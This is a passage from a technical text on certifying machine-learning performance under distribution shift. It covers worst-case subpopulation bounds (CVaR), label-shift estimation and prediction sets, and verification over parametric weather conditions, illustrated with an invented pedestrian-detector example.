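Suppose now that only recorded variables Z, such as the weather or the time of day, may decide which cases belong to the subpopulation. (Z stood for a failure in the discussion of reweighting. Here it follows the usage of this literature.) The weights are then a function of Z, and

E_P[w(Z) L] = E_P[w(Z) μ(Z)], where μ(Z) = E_P[L | Z]

is the conditional failure rate. The derivation above goes through with μ(Z) in place of L, so the worst case is the CVaR of the conditional failure rate.

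In the running example with α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of all the fog and half of the dusk. The bound is (10% × 12% + 10% × 3%) / 20% = 7.5%. The formula gives the same answer with η at 3%, the failure rate at dusk: 3% + (1/0.2) × 10% × (12% − 3%) = 7.5%.

Recording Z can never make the bound worse than the unrestricted one. For fixed η, max(0, L − η) is a convex function of L, so Jensen's inequality gives

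E_P[max(0, L − η) | Z] ≥ max(0, μ(Z) − η).

Averaging over Z and minimising over η shows that CVaR_α(μ(Z)) ≤ CVaR_α(L). The two are equal if Z determines the loss.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes both quantities from the average of the CVaRs computed within each instance. The same average, with contexts in place of instances, helps to explain the 12.5%. The weather stays as it is, but the adversary keeps only the worst fifth of the images in each context, which raises the failure rates to 5%, 15% and 60%. Their weighted average is 0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.1 × 60% = 12.5%, so the adversary can reach the unrestricted bound without changing the weather.

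Duchi and colleagues give an example of predicting Y from X in which using the conditional loss instead of the raw loss changes which group looks worst. In 85% of the data, X is positive and Y is very noisy. In the other 15%, X is negative and Y follows a different line with no noise. The CVaR of the raw loss mostly picks out positive cases whose noise happened to be large, which no model could predict better. The CVaR of the conditional loss picks out the negative cases, which the usual fit gets systematically wrong.

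Recording more variables moves the restricted bound towards the unrestricted one. Suppose half of the dusk images come from unlit streets, where the detector fails 5% of the time, and half from lit streets, where it fails 1% of the time. If the records include street lighting, the worst fifth consists of all the fog images and the unlit dusk images, and the bound rises from 7.5% to 8.5%. Splitting the fog images into light and dense fog has no effect at α = 0.2, because all of them are already in the worst fifth. At α = 0.05, the same split raises the bound from 12% to 16.5%.

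These figures assume that the failure rate for each value of Z is the same in the target. Duchi and colleagues also treat the case where an unrecorded variable can change the conditional loss by at most δ. Adding a constant to every conditional loss adds the same constant to the CVaR, so the bound rises by at most δ. If an unrecorded variable could add up to 2 percentage points to the failure rate in any context, the bound at α = 0.2 would be 9.5%.

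### Estimating the conditional failure rate

With three contexts, the engineer can count the failures in each. The 4,000 labelled samples include 400 foggy images with 48 failures and 800 dusk images with 24. Exact upper limits on the failure rate, at 95% joint confidence over the three contexts, are about 16% for fog and 4.6% for dusk. If the context shares are known, the certified bound at α = 0.2 is about 10%, compared with about 15% for the unrestricted CVaR with the same data and confidence.

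Counting fails when Z contains many variables or continuous ones, because few cases share the same value. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate μ by regression instead:

1. Split the data into several folds and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, fit any regression model that predicts the loss from Z, and find the 1 − α quantile of its predictions.
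3. On the fold set aside, compute the CVaR of the predictions.
4. Find the cases in that fold whose predictions exceed the quantile. Add up their actual losses minus their predicted losses, and divide by α times the size of the fold. Add this correction to the CVaR.
5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

Step 4 debiases the estimate. Suppose the regression predicts a 20% failure rate in fog, which is 8 points too high, but is right elsewhere. The CVaR of its predictions at α = 0.2 is 11.5%. Fog makes up half of the worst fifth, so the correction is −4 points and the estimate returns to 7.5%.

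The corrected estimate is close to the average actual loss on the held-out cases that the regression ranks worst. Errors in the size of the predictions cancel, but errors in the ranking do not. If the regression mistakes dusk for clear day and picks fog plus some clear-day images, the estimate is (12% + 1%) / 2 = 6.5%. A bad ranking makes the estimate too low, and the component look safer than it is, because no group of size α can have a higher expected loss than the worst one.

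Li and colleagues prove that if the regression's largest error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), the ranking error becomes negligible and the usual normal confidence interval is valid for large samples. They also give bounds for finite samples, but these contain an unspecified constant, so an engineer can't use them to calculate a number for a safety argument.

Subbaswamy and Adams (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a similar estimator for shifts in any conditional distribution the user chooses, holding the rest of the data distribution fixed. They also describe it as debiased. Li and colleagues dispute this because the method estimates the threshold η separately and because they believe the proof contains an error. The dispute concerns the accuracy of the estimate and its confidence interval, not the definition of the worst case.

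### Case studies

Li and colleagues tested their method as a way to choose between models with similar average performance. In one study, they compared four networks that classify satellite images from the Functional Map of the World into 62 types of land use, all with a validation accuracy of about 60%. Three had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They estimated worst-case losses on 11,483 validation images from before 2013, with Z consisting of location, region, cloudiness and other metadata, then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

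| Model | Validation loss | Later loss | Later loss, Africa | Later accuracy, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant risk training | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

The DenseNet with invariant risk training had the lowest average validation loss. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case loss over subpopulations, by a margin that grew as α fell, and it also did best on the later images. Its advantage over the runner-up was small on average but large in Africa. This is encouraging, but it involves only four models and one data set, and the later images may not be a subpopulation of the earlier ones. When Li and colleagues added the true class to Z, the worst-case losses of all the models rose considerably, as expected from the Jensen argument.

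Their other study looked at predicting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Earlier work had found that linear regression predicts the dose as well as more complex models do on average. Li and colleagues let Z be the full set of patient features and found that linear regression also matched the more complex models on subpopulations as small as 5%. But every model did badly on these small groups, with losses up to six times the average.

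Duchi and colleagues train models to minimise the worst case, which is harder than evaluating it because the conditional loss changes with every update to the model. They assume that this loss varies smoothly with the input and tune the degree of smoothness on held-out data. They trained linear classifiers with α = 0.4 on COMPAS, a data set on criminal reoffending. For each of seven demographic attributes, they split the test data in two and recorded the higher of the two error rates, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data. With ordinary training, these rates were between 37.5% and 44.6%. Minimising a worst case over the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes raised them by 1.2 to 10.9 percentage points. Minimising a worst case over the distribution of inputs alone, with the better of two smoothness settings, lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six attributes and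 left the seventh, whether the person was young, about the same.

The joint method did help in a word-similarity task, where the model learned from 1,989 individual human ratings. On about the worst 5% of the test set, ordinary training was barely better than random prediction. The joint method cut the error by nearly half, and the restricted method cut it further.

### Comparison with a fixed list of groups

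A simpler approach is to list the groups that matter and look at the worst of them. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train networks to minimise the highest loss over such a list, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). They found that it fails if applied naively to large networks, which can fit the training data perfectly and so have almost no training loss in any group. With stronger regularisation, accuracy on the worst group improved by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. For a safety argument, the worst group's failure rate can therefore be measured only on held-out data.

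In the running example, the worst context is fog, at 12%. This is an upper bound for any mix of the three contexts, including permanent fog, and does not depend on α. The CVaR over contexts is also 12% when α is at most 0.1, the share of fog in the source, and is lower for any larger α. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives generalisation bounds for this intermediate case, where the adversary reweights a given list of subgroups but can give none of them more than 1/α times its reference weight.

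A fixed list of subpopulations can miss their intersections. In the warfarin data, the error varies much more across combinations of age and race than across either variable alone. The CVaR over both variables covers every large enough combination without requiring a list.

Groups that depend on an unrecorded attribute are harder to protect. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that group DRO has no direct control over a group missing from its list and can leave that group worse off than ordinary training would. Training methods that don't need group labels only partly solve this problem. When the relevant attributes were unknown, the best algorithms in *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark with over 10,000 trained models, improved results for the worst group under only some types of shift.

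Like the list, the CVaR over recorded variables does not cover groups that the records don't identify. If people in a new style of winter coat make up a fifth of the source and the detector misses them more often in all weathers, the 7.5% bound does not apply to them. The unrestricted CVaR does cover them. As *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes, it limits the average loss in every group with a probability of at least α, however the group is defined. Its bound in the example is 5 points higher because it covers these additional groups.

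### Choosing α

One objection is that nobody knows the right α. Li and colleagues suggest setting it to a proxy group's share of the data. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the total, so α = 5% covers every group of at least that size. But this is only the size of the groups of interest in the source data, which may be a poor guide to the population where the component will be used.

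The usual reply is to report the whole curve:

| α | Bound, recorded contexts | Bound, any subpopulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.375 | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 50% |

Li and colleagues summarise the curve by the smallest α at which the worst case is still acceptable, which they call a certificate of robustness. A smaller value is better. If the engineer tolerates a 5% failure rate, the certificate is 0.375 with recorded contexts and 0.5 without them. The target in the example has size 0.5, so it passes in both cases, though it is exactly at the limit without recorded contexts. The bound falls as α grows, so bisection finds the certificate quickly.

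*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) uses the same idea to judge whether a treatment's effect will persist in a different population. In 82,993 observations from a 2009 survey, Jeong and Namkoong estimated that enrolment in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, increased visits to the doctor. The average effect was significant at the 99% level, but the effect on the worst 80% of the population was not significant. Over the following decade, the population changed and the average effect lost its significance. By contrast, in a survey experiment with 20,783 responses, describing public spending as "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" reduced support for it even in the worst 20%.

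The curve becomes harder to estimate as α falls. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that any estimator of the CVaR has a worst-case error of at least order 1/√(αn), so halving α requires about twice as much data for the same precision. At α = 0.05, the estimate depends on only about 200 of the 4,000 samples.

With a curve, the engineer still has to decide which α the deployment needs, and recorded contexts make that easier. Weather records might show that fog never exceeds 35% of driving in any candidate city. That is 3.5 times its source share, and if dusk also stays below 3.5 times its source share, the target is a subpopulation of size 1/3.5, or 0.286. The bound is then 6.15%, and the worst mix is 35% fog and 65% dusk. No city has that much dusk, but a single α allows this mix because it sets the same limit on the density ratio in every context. If the records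 also show that dusk never exceeds 30%, the worst mix is 35% fog, 30% dusk and 35% clear day, and the bound falls to 5.45%.

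## What can be guaranteed when only the class frequencies change?

Under label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), doesn't. For example, a car's object detector might be tested mostly on a ring road and then used near a school, with the same camera and lighting but far more pedestrians.

### An average over classes

Let each case be one object in view, Y its class, and a failure an object that the detector misses. If pedestrians look the same in both places, the detector misses the same fraction of them. Write r_k for the miss rate in class k and q_k for that class's share of the target. Then

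Q(failure) = Σ q_k r_k.

Here is an invented example with three classes:

| Class | Source share | Target share | Density ratio | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10% | 30% | 3 | 6% |
| Cyclist | 10% | 20% | 2 | 4% |
| Vehicle | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 1% |

The miss rate is 0.6% + 0.4% + 0.8% = 1.8% in the source and 1.8% + 0.8% + 0.5% = 3.1% in the target.

As with contexts, the rate under any class mix cannot exceed the rate for the worst class, which is 6% for pedestrians. This bound requires neither target data nor a radius. The smallest chi-squared ball that contains the target has a radius of 0.61 and gives an unrestricted bound of 12.2%. If only the class shares can change within that ball, the bound is 3.1%.

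If the engineer can limit the class shares, the worst case is the solution to a small linear program that maximises Σ q_k r_k over shares that are non-negative, add up to 1 and respect the limits. Suppose traffic counts show that pedestrians never exceed 35% of objects and cyclists never exceed 25%. The worst mix fills the classes in order of miss rate, highest first, which gives 35% pedestrians, 25% cyclists and 40% vehicles, and a bound of 3.5%. If pedestrians and cyclists together also never exceed 50%, the bound falls to 3.2%. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler limit that caps every share at 1/m, which makes the worst case the average miss rate of the m worst classes. A cap of 50% gives a bound of 5%.

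The miss rates are estimated from finite data. With 4,000 labelled objects in the source proportions, their exact upper limits at 95% joint confidence are about 9.1% for pedestrians, 6.6% for cyclists and 1.4% for vehicles. The certified bound is then about 4.8% for the target mix and 9.1% for any mix. The three limits hold simultaneously, so the engineer may choose the mix after seeing the data.

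### Recovering the frequencies from unlabelled data

When the class frequencies in the target are unknown, the obvious way to estimate them is to count the detector's predictions. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this "classify and count" and explain that it tends to inherit the classifier's bias. Take the simpler question of whether an image contains a pedestrian, and suppose the detector raises an alarm on 94% of images with a pedestrian and 2% of images without one. If 10% of images contain a pedestrian, it raises an alarm on 9.4% + 1.8% = 11.2% of all images, so counting alarms overstates the share with pedestrians.

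Under label shift the engineer can correct for this, because the detection and false-alarm rates carry over to the target. If π is the unknown share of images with a pedestrian, the alarm rate is 0.94π + 0.02(1 − π). An observed alarm rate of 0.296 gives

π = (0.296 − 0.02) / (0.94 − 0.02) = 0.30.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. Let f(X) be the predicted class, and let the confusion matrix C have entries C_ij = P(f(X) = i, Y = j), estimated from labelled source data. Let b_i be the share of target images on which the prediction is i, which needs no labels. The prediction depends on the true class only through the image, so its distribution within each class stays fixed, and

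b = C w, which gives w = C⁻¹ b,

where w_j is the density ratio of class j. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as C is invertible and every target class occurs in the source. After submitting their paper, Lipton and his co-authors learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

The same equation gives a test for label shift. Under these assumptions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has, so the engineer can compare predictions on source and target images instead of the images themselves.

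### Classes that the detector confuses

The two-class formula divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With a divisor of 0.92 and 1,000 unlabelled target images, sampling error in the alarm rate gives a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points on the share. For a poor detector with a detection rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, the divisor is 0.10 and the margin grows to about 26 points. If the two rates were equal, the alarm rate would contain no information about the share.

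With more classes, a near-singular matrix plays the role of the small divisor. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated weights by a constant times

(1/σ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + K log m / m),

for n labelled source cases, m unlabelled target cases and K classes. Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C, which is zero when the classifier cannot tell certain classes apart. For a perfect classifier, σ is the share of the rarest class, so rare classes also make the weights uncertain. The theorem explains the instability, but it's too demanding to certify much. It requires n to exceed 80 log(n)/σ², and in the two-class example, where σ is 0.094, that means roughly 105,000 labelled images.

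A better classifier can help only if the images themselves distinguish the classes. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) states this condition as linear independence of the class distributions. If images of one class were distributed like a mixture of the others, no method could recover the class frequencies.

Confusion between classes does less harm when their failure rates are similar. Suppose the detector separates vehicles well but can't tell pedestrians from cyclists. The engineer knows only that the two groups together make up half of the target. The linear program gives a miss rate between 2.5%, if that half is all cyclists, and 3.5%, if it is all pedestrians. That range may be narrow enough to use without knowing the proportion of each.

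### Prediction sets with weights by class

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, adapt weighted conformal prediction to label shift. A new case's weight can be computed from its input under covariate shift, but under label shift it depends on the unknown class, so they try every candidate class in turn. For candidate y, they give each calibration case the weight of its own class and the new case the weight w(y), and include y in the prediction set if its score is within the resulting threshold.

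With the true weights, the sets reach the desired coverage on average over calibration samples. With estimated weights, the proof guarantees coverage only as the amount of data used to estimate them grows without limit. In 1,000 simulations, the shares of three classes shifted from 10/60/30% to 30/20/50%. Ordinary conformal sets fell short of the desired coverage, while weighted sets reached it with either true or estimated weights. On a wine-quality data set whose class shares shifted from 10/40/50% to 40/50/10%, coverage was close to the desired level with true weights and slightly below it with estimated weights. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports that a similar correction, with three different estimators of the weights, also restored coverage for continuous outcomes.

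Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider calibrating each class separately, which avoids the weights. If the sets cover 95% of pedestrians, 95% of cyclists and 95% of vehicles, they cover 95% of any mix. This is the prediction-set version of the worst-class bound. Each class needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 cases for a finite threshold at 95% coverage. The sets are also usually larger, because they protect against mixes that may never occur.

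### Accounting for error in the weights

A safety argument needs a guarantee that allows for error in the estimated weights. Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, provide one by carrying confidence intervals through the solution of b = C w:

1. Compute an exact Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the K² entries of C and the K entries of b.
2. Solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of each row from the rows below it. At each subtraction, work out the smallest and largest values that the new entries could take.
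3. Solve for the weights from the last row upwards, again keeping lower and upper limits.
4. Pass the resulting intervals to the rejection-sampling method of Park and colleagues, which chooses the prediction sets for the worst weights in those intervals.

In the two-class example, with pedestrians in 10% of source images, the equations are

0.094 w₁ + 0.018 w₂ = 0.296
0.006 w₁ + 0.882 w₂ = 0.704.

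Subtracting 0.006/0.094 times the first row from the second leaves 0.881 w₂ = 0.685, so w₂ = 0.78, and the first row then gives w₁ = 3. Suppose the numbers come from 4,000 labelled source images and 4,000 unlabelled target images. At 95% overall confidence, the interval for the detection entry, 0.094, runs from about 0.082 to 0.107. Carrying all the intervals through the same steps gives a weight between about 2.4 and 3.7 for images with a pedestrian, and between 0.72 and 0.83 for the rest.

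Si and colleagues tested the method on five data sets, allowing a probability of 0.0005 that the sets exceed the permitted miss rate. These are the large shifts:

| Data set | Classes | Largest increase in a class share | Permitted miss rate | Labelled source cases | Unlabelled target cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC Heart (health survey) | 2 | 6% to 36.4% | 10% | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 10% to 40% | 10% | 27,000 | 19,997 |
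| AGNews (news articles) | 4 | 7.7% to 62.5% | 5% | 26,000 | 12,800 |
| Entity-13 (photographs) | 13 | 7.7% to 43.7% | 10% | 52,000 | 21,000 |
| ChestX-ray (X-ray images) | 6 | 4.5% to 44.5% | 30% | 67,200 | 35,200 |

They compared it with four baselines: sets that ignore the shift, the weighted conformal sets of Podkopaev and Ramdas, rejection sampling that treats the estimated weights as exact, and a conservative method that uses only the largest possible weight. Over 100 repetitions, their method and the conservative one stayed within the permitted miss rate in every experiment. The other three did not always do so, although weighted conformal prediction is designed to guarantee only average coverage.

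The conservative method divides the permitted miss rate by the largest weight. On the X-ray data that weight is 44.5/4.5, or 9.9, so the sets may miss only 3% of source cases instead of 30%. The interval method produced smaller sets on all five data sets, and by a large margin on CIFAR-10. For a small shift on CIFAR-10, from 10% to 18.2%, the two methods gave sets of similar size, probably because the conservative method then divides the miss rate by only 1.8, while the interval method must still allow for error in 110 separate estimates.

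Si and colleagues list small shifts and small calibration sets as the weaknesses of their approach. With too little data, the lower limit on a diagonal entry of the matrix can reach zero during elimination, and the algorithm stops without a usable answer. The intervals are also wider than necessary, because each step combines extreme values that could not all occur together. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) instead describes the possible weights by a set of constraints and proves that the resulting region is tighter. This makes the prediction sets smaller at the same confidence. The paper also obtains finite-sample coverage for conformal sets when the weights are unknown.

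*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) focuses on estimating the class frequencies. It starts with the predictions that the classifier is most confident about and updates the frequencies one sample at a time. A more accurate estimate helps in choosing which class mix to plan for, but a certified bound also requires a limit on the estimate's error.

### Training for an unknown mix

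Zhang and colleagues consider cases where no target data exist or where one model has to serve many places. On ImageNet, a standard network had an error rate of about 24% on average but about 80% on some classes. They train the network against an adversary that may choose any class frequencies within a KL ball around those of the training data. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of restricted ball for linear classifiers. Training alternates between updating the network on examples weighted by the adversary's class frequencies and letting the adversary shift weight towards the classes with the highest loss. If the adversary's frequencies leave the ball, a penalty pushes them back towards it.

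Zhang and his co-authors evaluated the trained networks under the worst class frequencies within a given distance. Their training method lowered the validation error by up to about 2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. On the training data the improvement was about 8 points, so much of it did not carry over to new images. A radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger radii made training unstable. They also found that training with a given radius did not produce a matching level of robustness, even on the training data. As with group DRO, the certificate has to come from held-out data.

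### When label shift is plausible

Label shift suits problems in which the class causes the observation. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a disease causing symptoms. During a pneumonia epidemic, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, so P(Y|X) changes, but people with pneumonia have the same symptoms as before.

Choosing the wrong shift model can make a component look much safer than it is. In the two-class example, the true share of target images with a missed pedestrian is 30% × 6% = 1.8%. An engineer who assumed covariate shift, with the detector's output as the only input X, would assume that 0.68% of target images without an alarm contain a pedestrian, as in the source. Images without an alarm make up 70.4% of the target, so the estimate would be 0.48%, about a quarter of the true share. Covariate shift conflicts much less with label shift when X is the full image,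 because the image largely determines whether a pedestrian is present.

For a perception component, label shift is most plausible when the same cameras watch the same streets in the same light and only the traffic changes. It also fits a deliberate change in sampling, such as a test set with equal numbers of each class. It is less plausible when the cause of an increase in pedestrians also changes how they look. Fog, for example, changes the detection rate, so the formula returns the wrong share. Benchmarks for "relaxed" label shift, such as Entity-13, also let the images within each class change.

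Crowds can hide a shift as dense fog did, though less obviously. Suppose the 6% miss rate for pedestrians combines a 5% rate for the nine tenths who walk alone with a 15% rate for those in crowds, who partly hide one another. If lone pedestrians make up 20% of the target and pedestrians in crowds make up 10%, the overall miss rate is 1.0% + 1.5% + 0.8% + 0.5% = 3.8% instead of 3.1%. The 6% ceiling also fails, because the miss rate on a street full of crowds could reach 15%. Treating the two groups as separate classes restores both results, but estimating their shares from unlabelled images then requires a classifier that can tell them apart.

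A class missing from the source is harder to deal with, because its miss rate is unknown and has to be taken as 100% in the bound. If electric scooters made up 3% of the target, the 3.1% in the example would rise to 0.97 × 3.1% + 3%, or 6.0%. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) gives confidence intervals for class shares when the target contains such a class, which could supply an upper limit on the scooters' share.

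## How are guarantees made over a range of weather or lighting?

The shift models so far change how often recorded categories occur. But fog density, light level and sun angle vary continuously, so categories are either too coarse to capture them or too fine to contain enough test images. A parametric shift family instead describes the conditions by a few numbers θ and assigns each value of θ a distribution P_θ of images and outcomes. The engineer chooses a range Θ, and the guarantee must hold for every θ in that range.

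Rendered fog is a simple example. Take a pixel that has brightness J in clear air and shows an object at distance d. The standard formula gives it the brightness

J e^(−θd) + A (1 − e^(−θd)),

where θ is the fog density and A is the brightness of the fog itself. This one number changes every pixel in the image. The family excludes the many implausible images that a pixel-based ambiguity ball would contain, but it holds fixed everything the formula leaves out, such as wet roads and the way people drive in fog. It can also describe fog denser than any in the test data. Reweighting can't do that, but the evidence then comes from the renderer and not from the road.

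### A bound for every condition, or for a mix

Let r(θ) be the failure rate at θ. The engineer may want an upper bound on r(θ) for every θ in Θ. Alternatively, the engineer may want a bound on the average of r(θ) over a distribution π that describes how often each value occurs:

∫ r(θ) π(dθ).

If π may be any distribution on Θ, the two bounds are the same, because the worst π is permanent fog at the worst density, just as the worst class mix consisted entirely of pedestrians. To get a smaller bound for the mix, the engineer has to limit how often the bad values occur.

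The appropriate bound depends on the safety claim. A car can have a low average failure rate over a year of driving and still fail very often on the few drives in dense fog.

### Testing on a grid

The most direct method needs only test images and a limit L on how fast the failure rate can change with θ, known as a Lipschitz constant:

1. Choose a grid of values and collect or render test images at each.
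2. Compute an upper confidence limit on the failure rate at each value. Divide the permitted error probability among the values, so that all the limits hold together.
3. Add an allowance for the values between grid points, based on L.

In an invented example, density runs from 0 for clear air to 1 for the densest fog in which the car may drive. The engineer tests 1,000 images at each of the 11 densities 0, 0.1, …, 1. For 95% joint confidence, each limit has to hold with 99.55% confidence. These are the results at seven of the densities:

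| Fog density | Failures in 1,000 | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 6.8% |
| 0.6 | 75 | 9.9% |
| 0.8 | 160 | 19.2% |
| 0.9 | 220 | 25.6% |
| 1.0 | 300 | 33.9% |

Suppose the failure rate can change by at most 10 percentage points over a density step of 0.1. Between two grid points, the failure rate is then at most either neighbour's limit plus 10 points times the distance to that neighbour, measured in steps. The smaller of these two bounds is highest where they are equal, at the average of the two limits plus 5 points. Between densities of 0.9 and 1.0, this maximum is 34.8%, which is the certified bound for the whole range.

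In thinner fog, the allowance matters more than the sampling error. If the engineer can accept a failure rate of 10%, the grid points are acceptable up to a density of 0.6, but the bound between 0.5 and 0.6 is 13.4%. Halving the grid spacing would halve the allowance. If the failure rate never falls as the fog thickens, no allowance is needed, because the limit at 0.6 also covers all thinner fog.

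However many densities the engineer tests, the results cannot rule out that the detector fails in a narrow band between two of them, so either assumption needs its own justification.

Limits on the mix reduce the bound much more. Suppose weather records show that density exceeds 0.2 in at most 20% of driving, 0.6 in at most 5% and 0.8 in at most 1%. If the failure rate never falls as density rises, the bound for the worst mix is 1% × 33.9% + 4% × 19.2% + 15% × 9.9% + 80% × 2.9%, or about 5%.

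A grid over several parameters requires many images. Eleven values each of fog density, light level and sun angle make 1,331 combinations, or 1.3 million images at 1,000 per combination. Making the confidence bounds hold for all combinations at once is a smaller problem, since it widens the margins by only about half.

### Proving a property for a whole range of images

Formal verification can cover every value in a range, one test image at a time. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, apply it to changes that have no simple formula. They train a generative network G that takes an image x and a few latent numbers z, and returns a changed version of the image, for example with more fog. The images to cover are

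S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where two further trained networks, μ and σ, set the centre and scale for each image. The proof that a classifier gives the right answer on all of S(x) works as follows:

1. Connect the generator to the classifier. The result is a single network in which only z varies.
2. Replace each sigmoid, the S-shaped function that produces a pixel value, by straight lines above and below it. This simplified network allows every output of the real one, and some others.
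3. Use a verification program to search for a z within the radius ε that leads to a wrong class. If none exists in the simplified network, none exists in the real one, and the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, run that z through the real network. If the real answer is also wrong, z is a genuine counterexample. If not, tighten the lines around the sigmoids to exclude it, and return to step 3.

Wu and colleagues tested small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. For each kind of change they took the first 100 images that the classifier got right, and allowed 20 minutes per image. The table gives the number of images with a complete proof:

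| Change | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (CIFAR-10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Brightness (CIFAR-10) | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Blur (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Rotation (MNIST) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (MNIST) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The program may run out of time before it finds a proof, so the classifier may still be right about an image that has none. The radius ε has no physical unit. σ(x) rescales it for each image, so ε = 0.5 does not correspond to any particular visibility in metres.

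Counting the images that have proofs gives a bound on the failure rate. If 16 of 100 randomly chosen images have no proof, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of such images is about 23%. Images with a proof cannot fail anywhere in the range, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 23% at every fog level and for every mix of levels. This bound needs no Lipschitz constant. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it would also have to include the images that the classifier gets wrong without fog. The bound is more conservative than a bound on r(θ) because it allows each image its own worst fog level.

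Training on the expected change makes robustness easier to prove. For shear on MNIST with ε = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could certify 62.4% of images after ordinary training and 86.6% after training on generated images. Accuracy under a shift is a poor guide to how much can be certified. Two classifiers trained without generated images had nearly the same accuracy on sheared images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but 37.0% of images could be certified for the first and 73.8% for the second.

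Similar problems appear in an annual competition for verification programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the environment. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance over small ranges of all five inputs. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Another benchmark joins an image generator to the controller of a taxiing aircraft, with two inputs for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the environment. In both, the search covers four or five dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. A third benchmark, Dist Shift, has far more inputs (792) and up to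 855,000 parameters.

These proofs also depend on the verification program being correct. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that a correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. It also describes a fault in that year's version of Marabou, the program that Wu and colleagues used. On a benchmark of vision transformers, Marabou could report that no counterexample existed where the organisers expected one.

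### Exact formulas in a control loop

Learned generators may not produce every image that can really occur. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, raise this objection and use exact geometric formulas instead. Their controllers choose an action from a picture of a simulated machine. The machine's state is uncertain, for instance because the angle of an arm may be anywhere between 40° and 45°, and the goal is to find every state that could follow:

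1. Divide the scene into objects, and specify how the state rotates or moves each one.
2. For every pixel of every object, compute linear functions of the rotation or movement that stay above and below the true pixel value.
3. Combine the objects into upper and lower bounds on the whole picture.
4. Pass these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. This gives a box that contains every possible next state.
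5. Repeat from that box for later time steps.

The method was tested on three standard tasks: a pendulum, a two-link arm and a cart that balances a pole. With colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, computing the image bounds took about 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm. The boxes were useful for several time steps but became looser with each one.

Their definition also permits changes of brightness and contrast, in which a pixel value p becomes ψp + φ, but the experiments only move objects. Fog would have exactly this form if everything in view were at the same distance d, with ψ = e^(−θd) and φ = A(1 − ψ). On a real street, objects are at different distances, so ψ and φ would have to vary across the image. Estornell and colleagues add that real-world use would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

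### Finding the light in which an aircraft can land

Many perception systems are too large or complicated for these proofs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, treat perception as a black box and search for the conditions in which the whole system is safe. In their main example, an aircraft uses a camera to land. A neural network finds known runway points in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation.

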